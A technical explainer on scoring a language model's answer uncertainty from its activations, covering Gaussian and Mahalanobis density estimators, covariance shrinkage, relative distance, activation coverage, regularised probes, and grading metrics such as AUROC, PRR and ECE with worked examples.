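# Density and regression estimators of uncertainty from a model's activations

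## What an uncertainty score from activations is, and how it is graded

Uncertainty quantification for a language model means giving each answer a score that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. Language models write equally fluent sentences whether or not the content is true, so a reader can judge little about an answer's correctness from the text alone. With a usable score, the reader can discard doubtful answers or send them to someone who will check. Researchers have tried computing the score from many sources, including the probability the model gives to its own words and the agreement among several answers to the same question. The estimators described here use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

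*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) classes activation methods as white-box, meaning they work only where the user can inspect the model's internals. The paper had to leave them out of its tests of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that does not expose its activations. Most activation methods are faster than agreement methods because they need one run of the model instead of several.

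### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part to process each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the softmax function to convert the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from those probabilities.

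The hidden state, $h^{(l)}$, is the vector for one token after layer $l$. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and its hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, call a single coordinate at a single layer a neuron, $h^{(l,i)}$, so this model has about 131,000 neurons per token. (Other authors reserve "neuron" for units inside the feed-forward part.) The layer update, $y^{(l,i)} = h^{(l,i)} - h^{(l-1,i)}$, is the change in a coordinate from one layer to the next.

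Hidden states are worth examining because the model computes its token probabilities from the last one. Anything that can be worked out from the probabilities can therefore also be worked out from that state, but not the reverse. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. Although the information is in the state, an estimator with limited training data may still fail to find it.

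Each token has its own hidden state, so an uncertainty estimator needs a rule for which states to use. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, Dakhmouche and colleagues tried using either the hidden state of the answer token alone or the average over all $T$ tokens of the question and the answer, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t^{(l)}$. Attention has already carried information from the question into the answer token's state, so averaging isn't needed to include it. Averaging also dilutes the answer token's state, which contributes only about one hundredth of the average when the question has a hundred tokens.

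### Questions, answers and labels

Fitting an estimator requires questions, the model's answers, and a label marking each answer correct or incorrect. Dakhmouche and colleagues used MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and compared it with the official answer. They used 99,842 questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set and about 14,000 from its test set. The labels depend on the model as well as the questions, since another model will get different questions wrong.

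Free-text answers are harder to label because exact matching marks "10 cents" wrong when the reference is "$0.10". Kang and colleagues describe the common alternatives, measuring word overlap or using a second language model as a judge, and note that the judge has its own biases. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Liang and colleagues first matched the answer against a list of accepted aliases. Where that failed, they used a separate model to test whether the answer and an alias imply each other, which happened for fewer than 4% of questions. Label errors usually affect both training and grading, because the same procedure usually produces the labels for both.

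### Uncertain about what?

A model asked what year the war ended may spread its probabilities over several years because the question does not specify which war. If the question instead asks for the date of a specific, obscure treaty, a spread over several years occurs because the model lacks the fact. Dakhmouche and colleagues call the first kind semantic uncertainty and the second factual uncertainty. They relate the pair to an older distinction in statistics between aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. They used multiple-choice questions to isolate factual uncertainty, since fixed options leave little room for variation in wording.

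A sensible answer to an ambiguous question can still be labeled "incorrect", so an estimator trained on such labels will flag ambiguity as well as ignorance. Kang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that grading a score against correctness inherently targets epistemic uncertainty.

Uncertainty is different from correctness, since a model can be confident and wrong or unsure and right. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictive state and point out that it has no ground truth, so researchers have to grade uncertainty scores against something else. In 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed, scores were graded against correctness. Most methods that work from hidden states also train on correctness labels, so what the literature calls an uncertainty score from activations is usually a prediction of correctness.

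How much this matters depends on whether uncertainty and correctness have a common source inside the model. Patel, Chen and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026). They took the quarter of MMLU questions with the most concentrated option probabilities (confident) and the quarter with the least concentrated (uncertain), then split each by whether the model's answer was correct. They used a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a hidden state as many features, few of them active at once) to look for features that were more active in one of these four groups than another. In Llama, 700 features were associated with uncertainty only, 255 with incorrectness only and 102 with both. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while switching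 off incorrectness features had almost no effect.

So there is some separation, but the sorting depends heavily on how the questions are split. When Patel and colleagues split them at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features stayed in that category, and most of the rest moved into "both". The overlapping features are also useful for an estimator. Using just three of them, from one layer, to choose which 53% of the questions to answer raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. A good correctness predictor may well use both the model's uncertainty and other signs of error, and its grade doesn't show how much it relies on each.

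### Two kinds of estimator, and two meanings of "regression"

A density estimator models how activations are distributed. For one layer update, it fits one distribution to the values from training questions the model answered correctly and another to the values from questions it got wrong. In the simplest version, each distribution is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The estimator scores a new answer by how probable its activations are under one of the curves (a single-class score) or by the log of the ratio between the two probabilities (a likelihood-ratio score). Other versions fit one distribution to the whole hidden state and use the Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean scaled by the covariance of the data.

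A regression estimator, in the more common sense, predicts the label directly. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Training picks the weights that best reproduce the labels. When there are more neurons than questions, many sets of weights would fit the training labels by chance, so a penalty or prior pulls the weights towards simpler values. This is called regularisation, and a regularised regression from activations to correctness is called a direct probe.

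The same papers also use "regression" for something else. A layer-to-layer regression predicts each layer update from the previous layer's hidden state and scores how surprising the actual update is. It uses correctness labels only to divide the training answers into two groups, with a separate regression for each. Dakhmouche and colleagues use both kinds, first computing features with layer-to-layer regressions and then combining them with a direct regression that predicts correctness. To interpret a result in which "regression" beat "density", a reader needs to know which kind of regression was tested.

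### Grading the ranking

The usual baseline is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which needs no fitting. It is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, $\max_c p(c \mid x)$, where $c$ runs over the possible answers to question $x$. Dakhmouche and colleagues treat it as the method to beat on multiple-choice questions. In work on long answers, MSP means maximum sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities over the whole output.

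Take six answers with these scores, four of them correct. The last column comes in further below.

| Answer | Score | Correct? | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | yes | 1 |
| b | 0.98 | yes | 1 |
| c | 0.97 | yes | 1 |
| d | 0.96 | no | 0.5 |
| e | 0.95 | yes | 0.5 |
| f | 0.94 | no | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Four correct and two incorrect answers make eight pairs. All four correct answers score higher than f, and a, b and c score higher than d, but e scores lower than d. The correct answer has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A tie usually counts as half a win, but the formal definition in *Predicting accurate probabilities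 with a ranking loss* (2012) counts it as a full win, which would give an AUROC of 1 to a score that is the same for every answer.

In the experiments of Dakhmouche and colleagues, MSP reached 0.809 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.650 on Qwen3-8B. A direct probe on the answer token's neurons reached 0.805 on Llama and 0.827 on Qwen. With averaged states, the same probe scored about nine points lower, at 0.718 and 0.731. But on Llama, the density score fitted only to correct answers did slightly better with averaging, rising from 0.798 to 0.805, so their tables don't fully support their conclusion that the answer token alone works better in general.

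Liang and colleagues measured how much hidden states improve a probe that already has token probabilities and a set of sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding hidden states raised the probe's performance from 0.884 to 0.908 on TriviaQA and from 0.803 to 0.807 on MMLU. Activations may add least on multiple-choice questions like MMLU's, which much of this work uses.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) grades the ranking by what a user would do with it. Reject the least certain answer, then the next, and record the accuracy of what remains. For the six answers above, accuracy starts at 0.67, goes to 0.80 without f, dips to 0.75 without e, and is 1 from then on. The average over the six stages is 0.869. Random rejection would leave it at 0.667, and an ideal score that discards both errors first would average 0.911. PRR is the share of the possible gain:

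$$\text{PRR} = \frac{0.869 - 0.667}{0.911 - 0.667} \approx 0.83$$

A value of 0 means rejection is no better than random, and 1 means it is ideal. Values can also be negative. Kang and colleagues report −0.024 for one attention-based score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Grading the probabilities

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Someone who wants to act on "94% sure" needs the number itself to be right, meaning that about 94% of the answers with that score are correct. A score with this property is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from it. One sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

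$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten equal-width bins, all six answers fall into the top one. Their average score is 0.965, their accuracy is 0.667, and the ECE is 0.30. That ECE is bad, even though the score ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly. Reversing the order of the six scores would leave the ECE at 0.30 but lower the AUROC to 0.125. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, warn that fixed bins work poorly for scores bunched together like these. They also give a standard example of the opposite failure: in a city where it rains every other day, a daily forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless.

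Isotonic regression corrects the calibration of a score that already ranks answers well. This is a third use of "regression", unrelated to the two above. The method replaces the scores with values that are as close as possible to the labels (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) while never decreasing as the original score rises. The algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the labels in order of score, which from f up to a are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Answer e has a 1 and the higher-scored d has a 0, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. The other labels are already in order, and the last column of the table shows the result. Among answers with the same new score, that score equals their accuracy, so the ECE on these six answers is zero.

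The order is unchanged, except that d and e now tie. A tied pair counts as half, so the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.9375. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers the AUROC on the data used for fitting. With thousands of answers the change is usually slight, and on new answers a tie may lower the AUROC a little as easily as raise it.

Six answers are far too few, as the certainties of 0 and 1 in the table show. In practice, practitioners fit the correction on a held-out set and assume that later questions come from the same source. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes the method controls ECE on new data as the held-out set grows. The main alternative, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It creates no ties but has no such guarantee.

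Because recalibration is so easy, ECE after calibration is a poor way to choose between estimators. On Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of MSP from 0.258 to 0.013, the lowest of all the scores Dakhmouche and colleagues compared on that model, but MSP also had the lowest AUROC. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* gives a theoretical reason to treat ECE and AUROC separately. Isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities if the ranking is the best possible, but no increasing correction of this kind can reverse the order of two wrongly ranked answers.

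## Density estimators: fitting a distribution to the activations

### One Gaussian per neuron

The simplest density estimator treats every neuron on its own, with one Gaussian (bell curve) for its layer update $y$ on correct answers and another on incorrect ones:

$$y \mid \text{correct} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1, \sigma_1^2), \qquad y \mid \text{incorrect} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

Fitting needs no optimisation. The mean $\mu_1$ is the average update over the correct answers, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance around that average. The incorrect answers give $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ in the same way. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives about 508,000 means and variances, but each one summarises a single column of numbers, and Dakhmouche and colleagues had almost 100,000 questions to estimate it from.

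With the correct-answer curve, the single-class score is

$$-\log p(y \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{(y-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \log\left(\sigma_1\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

The first term grows with the squared distance from the mean, and the second is the same for every answer. The likelihood-ratio score is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{correct})}{p(y \mid \text{incorrect})} = \frac{(y-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(y-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

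Suppose a neuron's update averages 0.2 on correct answers and −0.1 on incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. An update of 0.4 has a log ratio of 0.42, so it is about 1.5 times as probable under the correct-answer curve as under the incorrect-answer curve. An update of 0 has a log ratio of −0.06, which slightly favours "incorrect". The single-class score is 0.31 for both updates, because both lie 0.2 from the correct-answer mean. This score measures how far the update is from that mean, but not whether it has moved towards the incorrect answers.

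If the two curves in this example are exactly right, the likelihood ratio from this one neuron has an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the single-class score. In practice the gap is much smaller. When Dakhmouche and colleagues used the answer token's activations, the likelihood ratio beat the correct-answer score on all four of their models, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points of AUROC. When they averaged activations over the question and answer, the two scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

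Part of the reason may be how Dakhmouche and colleagues combined the neurons. If neurons were independent within each class, their log ratios could be added up, but they aren't, so adding counts the same evidence many times. Dakhmouche and colleagues instead kept the 100 scores whose averages differed most between correct and incorrect answers, relative to the spread within each group, and fed those to a regularised logistic regression. This selection can find neurons for which even a single-class score works well, such as neurons whose updates are more scattered on incorrect answers. However, their "single-class" estimators still need labelled examples of both classes for the final step.

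### Mahalanobis distance

Scoring neurons separately ignores how they vary together. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 across the training answers and the correlation between them is 0.9, an answer that puts both neurons 1 above their means is ordinary. It would be very unusual for an answer to put one neuron 1 above its mean and the other 1 below, even though each neuron is just as far from its mean.

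The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its inputs are a hidden state $h$ and the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training hidden states, and its output is a single number:

$$\text{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but papers on uncertainty usually call it the distance. It is 1.05 for the ordinary answer above and 20 for the unusual one. For a Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood equals MD/2 plus a constant, so ranking answers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by a single-class score with full covariance.

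One can also write the distance as a sum over directions, which makes its weaknesses easier to see:

$$\text{MD}(h) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

The directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and variations in the data along different directions are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ is the variance along direction $d$, and $l_d$ is how far the hidden state lies from the mean in that direction. In the example, the direction in which the two neurons move together has variance 1.9, and the direction in which they move apart has variance 0.1. The squared deviation is 2 in both cases, so the distances are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1.

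The usual reference for this score in deep networks is Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to detect images unlike an image classifier's training data. They computed a mean for each image category and one covariance shared by all categories, then scored a new image by its distance to the nearest mean. They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In separating these photographs from pictures of house numbers, the softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899 and the Mahalanobis distance at the final layer had 0.939. Computing a distance at every layer and weighting the layers with a logistic regression raised the AUROC to 0.984. Regressions were therefore used to combine density scores before the method was applied to language models.

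A language model answering free-form questions has no short list of categories. The usual adaptation averages the final hidden states over all the generated tokens and fits one Gaussian to these averages (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024). Other versions compute a distance for each token. *Rainproof* (2022) argues that one Gaussian assumes a single cluster, whereas a text generator's hidden states form several. The mean may then fall in an empty region between clusters, where an unfamiliar answer would get a better score than a typical one.

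This version also differs from the per-neuron model in that its Gaussian describes the training data as a whole, regardless of which answers the model gets right. A large distance therefore means that an input is unlike the training data. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, warns that such scores cannot detect an ambiguous question on a familiar topic.

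### Why the covariance is hard to estimate

A covariance matrix for $D$ coordinates has $D(D+1)/2$ distinct entries. For $D = 4{,}096$, as in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 8,390,656 entries, in addition to the 4,096 means. A thousand training answers provide about 4.1 million numbers, fewer than the entries to estimate.

With a thousand answers, the distance cannot be computed as written, because the formula divides by the estimated variance along each direction. A thousand points span at most 999 dimensions around their mean, so that variance is exactly zero along at least 3,097 directions.

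Having more answers than coordinates removes the zeros but not the problem. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the estimated eigenvalues are always more spread out than the true ones. The largest are too large and the smallest are too small, and inverting the matrix turns the smallest into the largest weights. The size of the effect is known exactly for the case where the true variance is 1 in every direction. A formula due to Marčenko and Pastur gives these values for 4,096 coordinates:

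| Training answers | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Weight on the narrowest direction (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 9.14 | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 3.63 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 2.69 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.6 |

With 5,000 answers, the narrowest direction adds 111 to a new answer's distance on average, when it should add 1. All the true variances are equal, so this direction looks narrow only because these 5,000 answers happened to vary little along it. Many other directions get inflated weights too, and together they can obscure the few that carry information about the answer.

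Real activations are even harder to fit, because their true variances differ enormously between directions. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) fitted Gaussians to the 768-coordinate features of BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models used for classifying text. The smallest eigenvalues were around $10^{-12}$. Dividing by a number that small multiplies any deviation by about a trillion, so even rounding errors can affect the score.

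### Shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf's remedy is to mix the sample covariance $S$ with a much simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma^* = \rho\, m I + (1-\rho)\, S$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $m$ is the average variance, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The directions stay the same, but every eigenvalue moves towards $m$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the smallest estimated variance in the 5,000-answer case rises from 0.009 to 0.31, and the weight on that direction falls from 111 to 3.3.

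The best weight depends on two quantities. One is $\beta^2$, the expected squared error of the sample covariance. The other is $\alpha^2$, the squared distance between the true covariance and the simple matrix $mI$:

$$\rho = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

If the sample covariance is accurate, $\beta^2$ is small and there is little shrinkage. In the table's example the simple matrix is exactly right, so $\alpha^2$ is zero and it is best to discard the sample covariance entirely. The true covariance is unknown in real problems, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate the weight from the sample. They prove that the estimated weight does as well as the best one when there are many observations and many variables, and their simulations suggest that 20 of each is usually enough. The result doesn't require the data to be Gaussian.

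This weight minimises the error in the covariance, but the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance, so the weight is not optimised for uncertainty scores. *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) applies the shrinkage to the inverse eigenvalues instead. Neither method uses correctness labels, so a more accurate covariance need not give a better ranking of answers. Fitting one shrunk covariance to both correct and incorrect answers gives shrinkage discriminant analysis, which is closely related to regression.

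### The diagonal model and dimension reduction

The diagonal model sets every covariance between neurons to zero and keeps only the 4,096 variances. Inverting a diagonal matrix only requires taking one over each variance, so the instability mostly disappears. But ignoring the covariances biases the estimate. In the two-neuron example, the diagonal distance is 2 for both the ordinary answer and the unusual one. Ledoit and Wolf caution that imposing a structure like this without knowing that it holds can produce an estimate far from the truth.

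A density model that describes the data poorly can still rank answers well. The per-neuron model is diagonal, yet its likelihood-ratio version had an AUROC of 0.807 on Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as the direct probe on the answer token. The logistic regression on top probably helps, since it can give less weight to neurons that carry the same evidence.

Another option is to keep the correlations but reduce the number of coordinates first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. With 100 directions left, the covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, which a few thousand answers are enough to estimate.

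Robust density estimation, which Yoo and colleagues developed, combines dimension reduction with protection against outliers. It starts from the hidden states of the training examples and has three steps:

1. Kernel PCA reduces the number of coordinates. It works like ordinary PCA, but on a curved transformation of the data, which it handles through the similarities between pairs of examples. A direction in the new space can therefore stand for a curved pattern in the original one.
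2. The minimum covariance determinant method chooses a subset of the examples. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume that the data fill, so the method looks for the subset, of a chosen size, that is packed most tightly. Trying all subsets is impossible. The standard algorithm fits a Gaussian to one subset, keeps the examples closest to it, fits again, and repeats until the subset stops changing.
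3. The mean and covariance of that subset define a Gaussian, and the score is a new example's likelihood under it.

The reduction has to come first because a subset with fewer examples than coordinates has a covariance matrix with determinant zero. Without the reduction, many subsets would tie for the smallest determinant.

Yoo and colleagues designed their method to detect adversarial examples, which are texts altered by a few words to change a classifier's decision. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, and fitting it required no adversarial examples. It has two weaknesses when used to judge answers. Kernel PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and may discard the ones that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The subset step also excludes rare examples even when nothing is wrong with them, so a correct answer to an unusual question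 will probably get a low likelihood.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The distance would have a problem even with a perfect estimate of the covariance, because it adds up contributions from every direction and most directions may be irrelevant. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) took a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and tested whether the distance could separate those photographs from similar ones in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs lay farther out along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two sets had similar average distances along the remaining directions, but those directions contributed much of the total, and AUROC was only 0.750.

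Their fix is to subtract a second distance, measured to a "background" Gaussian that they fitted to all the training data without regard to category:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \text{MD}(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)$$

The two contributions nearly cancel along a direction where the category's Gaussian and the background Gaussian agree. AUROC rose to 0.811, and in a simulation where only one dimension separated familiar from unfamiliar points, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

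Up to a constant and a factor of two, RMD is a log-likelihood ratio. It has the same form as the likelihood-ratio score for single neurons, with the background data in place of the incorrect answers. RMD can therefore provide some of the benefit of a ratio without any examples of errors, if the background data are a reasonable substitute for them.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the method to language models that summarise and translate. For a summariser trained on BBC news articles, they fitted one Gaussian to the averaged hidden states of 10,000 of those articles and a background Gaussian to those of 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. They did the same for summaries, using human-written ones for the BBC articles and the model's own for the web documents. A positive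 score means that a text is closer to the general web than to BBC news, relative to how spread out each is.

In these tests, AUROC measures how well a score separates the familiar source from another one, not correct output from incorrect. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. For chat dialogues, which look nothing like news, the plain distance already scored 0.995. The relative distance therefore helps mostly with unfamiliar texts that resemble the familiar ones. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) finds the same weakness of the plain distance on images and reports that adjusting the covariance improves both distances.

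The relative distance can also make detection worse. On legal text, switching from the plain distance to the relative one lowered a translation model's detection scores from 0.511 to 0.389 for inputs and from 0.482 to 0.355 for outputs. Values below 0.5 mean that legal sentences tended to look more familiar than test sentences from the model's own domain. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that the legal set had the highest single-word overlap with the training data of any test set (48.8%), which may explain the low scores. If a text is closer to the training data than to the background, the relative distance will mark it as safe even if the translation is bad.

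Further training of the network can remove the need for the correction. On a test of recognising requests that a digital assistant doesn't support, switching from the plain distance to the relative one raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 when BERT had only general pre-training. After Ren, Fort and colleagues trained BERT on the supported requests, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. They suggest that this training removed most of the uninformative directions. Training can also make the network map unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones (feature collapse), and then no distribution fitted to those activations can tell the inputs apart.

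### Poor results on language model answers

Vashurin and colleagues tested all three methods on answers from Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on tasks ranging from trivia questions to summarisation. They grouped the answers into seven bands by length and computed the PRR in each band. The PRR ranged from −0.48 to 0.12 for the Mahalanobis distance, from −0.22 to 0.16 for robust density estimation, and from −0.14 to 0.14 for the relative distance, so no method was much better than random rejection in any band. The PRR for maximum sequence probability ranged from 0.26 to 0.71.

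The fits used only 1,000 training examples per dataset. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so with this few examples their sample covariance has no inverse, and a score computed from it depends on how the software works around that. This may explain some of the bad results, but probably not all of them, because robust density estimation reduces the number of coordinates first and did hardly any better. The more basic problem seems to be that these scores measure unfamiliarity, and a model can easily be wrong about a familiar topic. The per-neuron model makes cruder assumptions about the activations but uses correctness labels, and it did about as well as a direct probe.

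A measure of unfamiliarity can still be useful when combined with another score. Vashurin and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that combines the ranking by Mahalanobis distance with a ranking based on token probabilities. The hybrid was among the best methods overall for question answering.

### Estimators without a Gaussian

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so they can handle several separate clusters. They store the training activations and score a new answer by its distance to, say, the tenth-closest one. But they have to keep all the data, which takes about 0.8 gigabytes per layer for 100,000 answers with 4,096 coordinates each, at 16 bits per number. The few coordinates with the largest variance also dominate the Euclidean distance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance tends to give too much weight to the directions with the smallest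 variance.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump $K$ on each of the $n$ stored activation vectors $a_j$ and averages them:

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(a - a_j)$$

Surprise adequacy, a measure from software testing, applies kernel density estimation to "activation traces", the values of a chosen set of neurons for one input. The likelihood version is $-\log \hat{p}(a)$, where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the estimated density at trace $a$, and testers use it to find inputs that differ from what the network saw in training. A second version, which doesn't estimate a density, divides the distance to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. Kernel estimates work badly in thousands of dimensions, because even the closest stored trace is far away and the result depends mainly on the kernel width.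 To reduce this problem, testers usually leave out neurons that barely vary.

Neuron activation coverage avoids the problem of high dimension by going back to one neuron at a time, with a histogram instead of a Gaussian. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, restate the method, which others had introduced for image classifiers. It starts with a quantity $L$, the divergence between the network's output probabilities and a uniform guess. For a neuron with activation $z$, it computes

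$$\hat{z} = \sigma\left(z \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The derivative brings in how strongly the neuron affects the output, so a neuron with no influence always gets 0.5, whatever its activation. The histogram of $\hat{z}$ over the training data gives a density $\kappa(\hat{z})$, and the neuron's coverage is

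$$\Phi(\hat{z}) = \frac{1}{r}\min\bigl(\kappa(\hat{z}),\, r\bigr)$$

The constant $r$ sets how common a value has to be to count as fully covered. With $r = 2$, a density of 0.5 gives a coverage of 0.25, and any density of 2 or more gives 1. Without this cap, a few neurons with very peaked histograms could dominate the score. The method averages the coverage over the neurons in each layer and sums these averages across layers. Uncertainty is one over the total. Computing the derivatives takes one backward pass per input.

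Franke and colleagues extended coverage to networks that predict a number instead of a category. ("Regression" in their paper describes the network, not the estimator.) Such a network has no output probabilities, so they replaced $L$ with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average output. They trained small networks, with 128 neurons per hidden layer, on ten public datasets and made unfamiliar data by shifting every input by about four standard deviations. They compared coverage with two other measures, the disagreement among ten separately trained networks and the disagreement among ten runs of one network with randomly disabled neurons. In six of the ten datasets, coverage correlated better than either with whether an input had been shifted.

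On ordinary test data the result was reversed, and in seven of the ten datasets coverage had the weakest correlation of the three with the size of the network's error. Franke and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the score responds to unfamiliar data and little else. It would be a serious defect for ranking a language model's answers, because most of the errors that matter there may be on ordinary questions.

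## Regression estimators: predicting correctness, or predicting the next layer

### The direct probe and its penalties

A direct probe skips the modelling of activations and predicts the label from them. For answer $j$ with activations $a_j$, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top a_j + b)}}$$

Fitting has to find one weight in $w$ for each neuron, plus the offset $b$. With $u_j = 1$ for correct answers and $u_j = 0$ for incorrect ones, the best values are those that minimise

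$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[u_j\log p_j + (1-u_j)\log(1-p_j)\bigr] + \lambda P(w)$$

The sum is the logistic loss. A correct answer adds 0.11 to it if the probe gave that answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gave it 0.1. The second term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Software often asks for the inverse, $C = 1/\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. The usual choices for $P(w)$ are:

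| Penalty | $P(w)$ |
|---|---|
| L2 (ridge) | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ |
| L1 (lasso) | $\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ |
| Elastic net | $\alpha\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ |

The elastic net becomes L2 at $\alpha = 0$ and L1 at $\alpha = 1$.

An L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so weights get small but almost never reach exactly zero. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weights of every size, so a neuron's weight stays at zero unless moving it would lower the logistic loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. With a strong penalty, most neurons' weights stay at zero.

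### Correlated neurons

Many neurons carry overlapping information, and the penalties distribute weight among them differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations on every question, and fitting the labels requires a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L2 penalty is 0.5 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0.25 if it is split evenly, so L2 splits it. The L1 penalty is 1 either way, so L1 favors neither arrangement. The elastic net penalty with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.75 for one neuron and 0.625 for the even split, so the elastic net also splits the weight, while still setting the weights of useless neurons to zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced the method partly for this grouping effect, in which strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together.

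Real neurons are not exact copies, so an L1 probe does favour one in each correlated group, but a small change in the training data can change which one. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They fitted L1 probes to 348,160 units inside the feed-forward layers (the other meaning of "neuron") of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They trained only on questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which leaves out the hardest cases to label.

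On TriviaQA, the probe kept nine units and had an AUROC of 0.811. In a repeat of the experiment, it kept ten units and had an AUROC of 0.820. Seven of those ten correlated above 0.7 with at least one unit the probe had left out, as did 19 of the 22 units selected across three datasets. Cavus and colleagues also refitted the TriviaQA probe on resampled training data. On average, two fits shared 47% of the units that either selected, or about six units if each fit selected ten.

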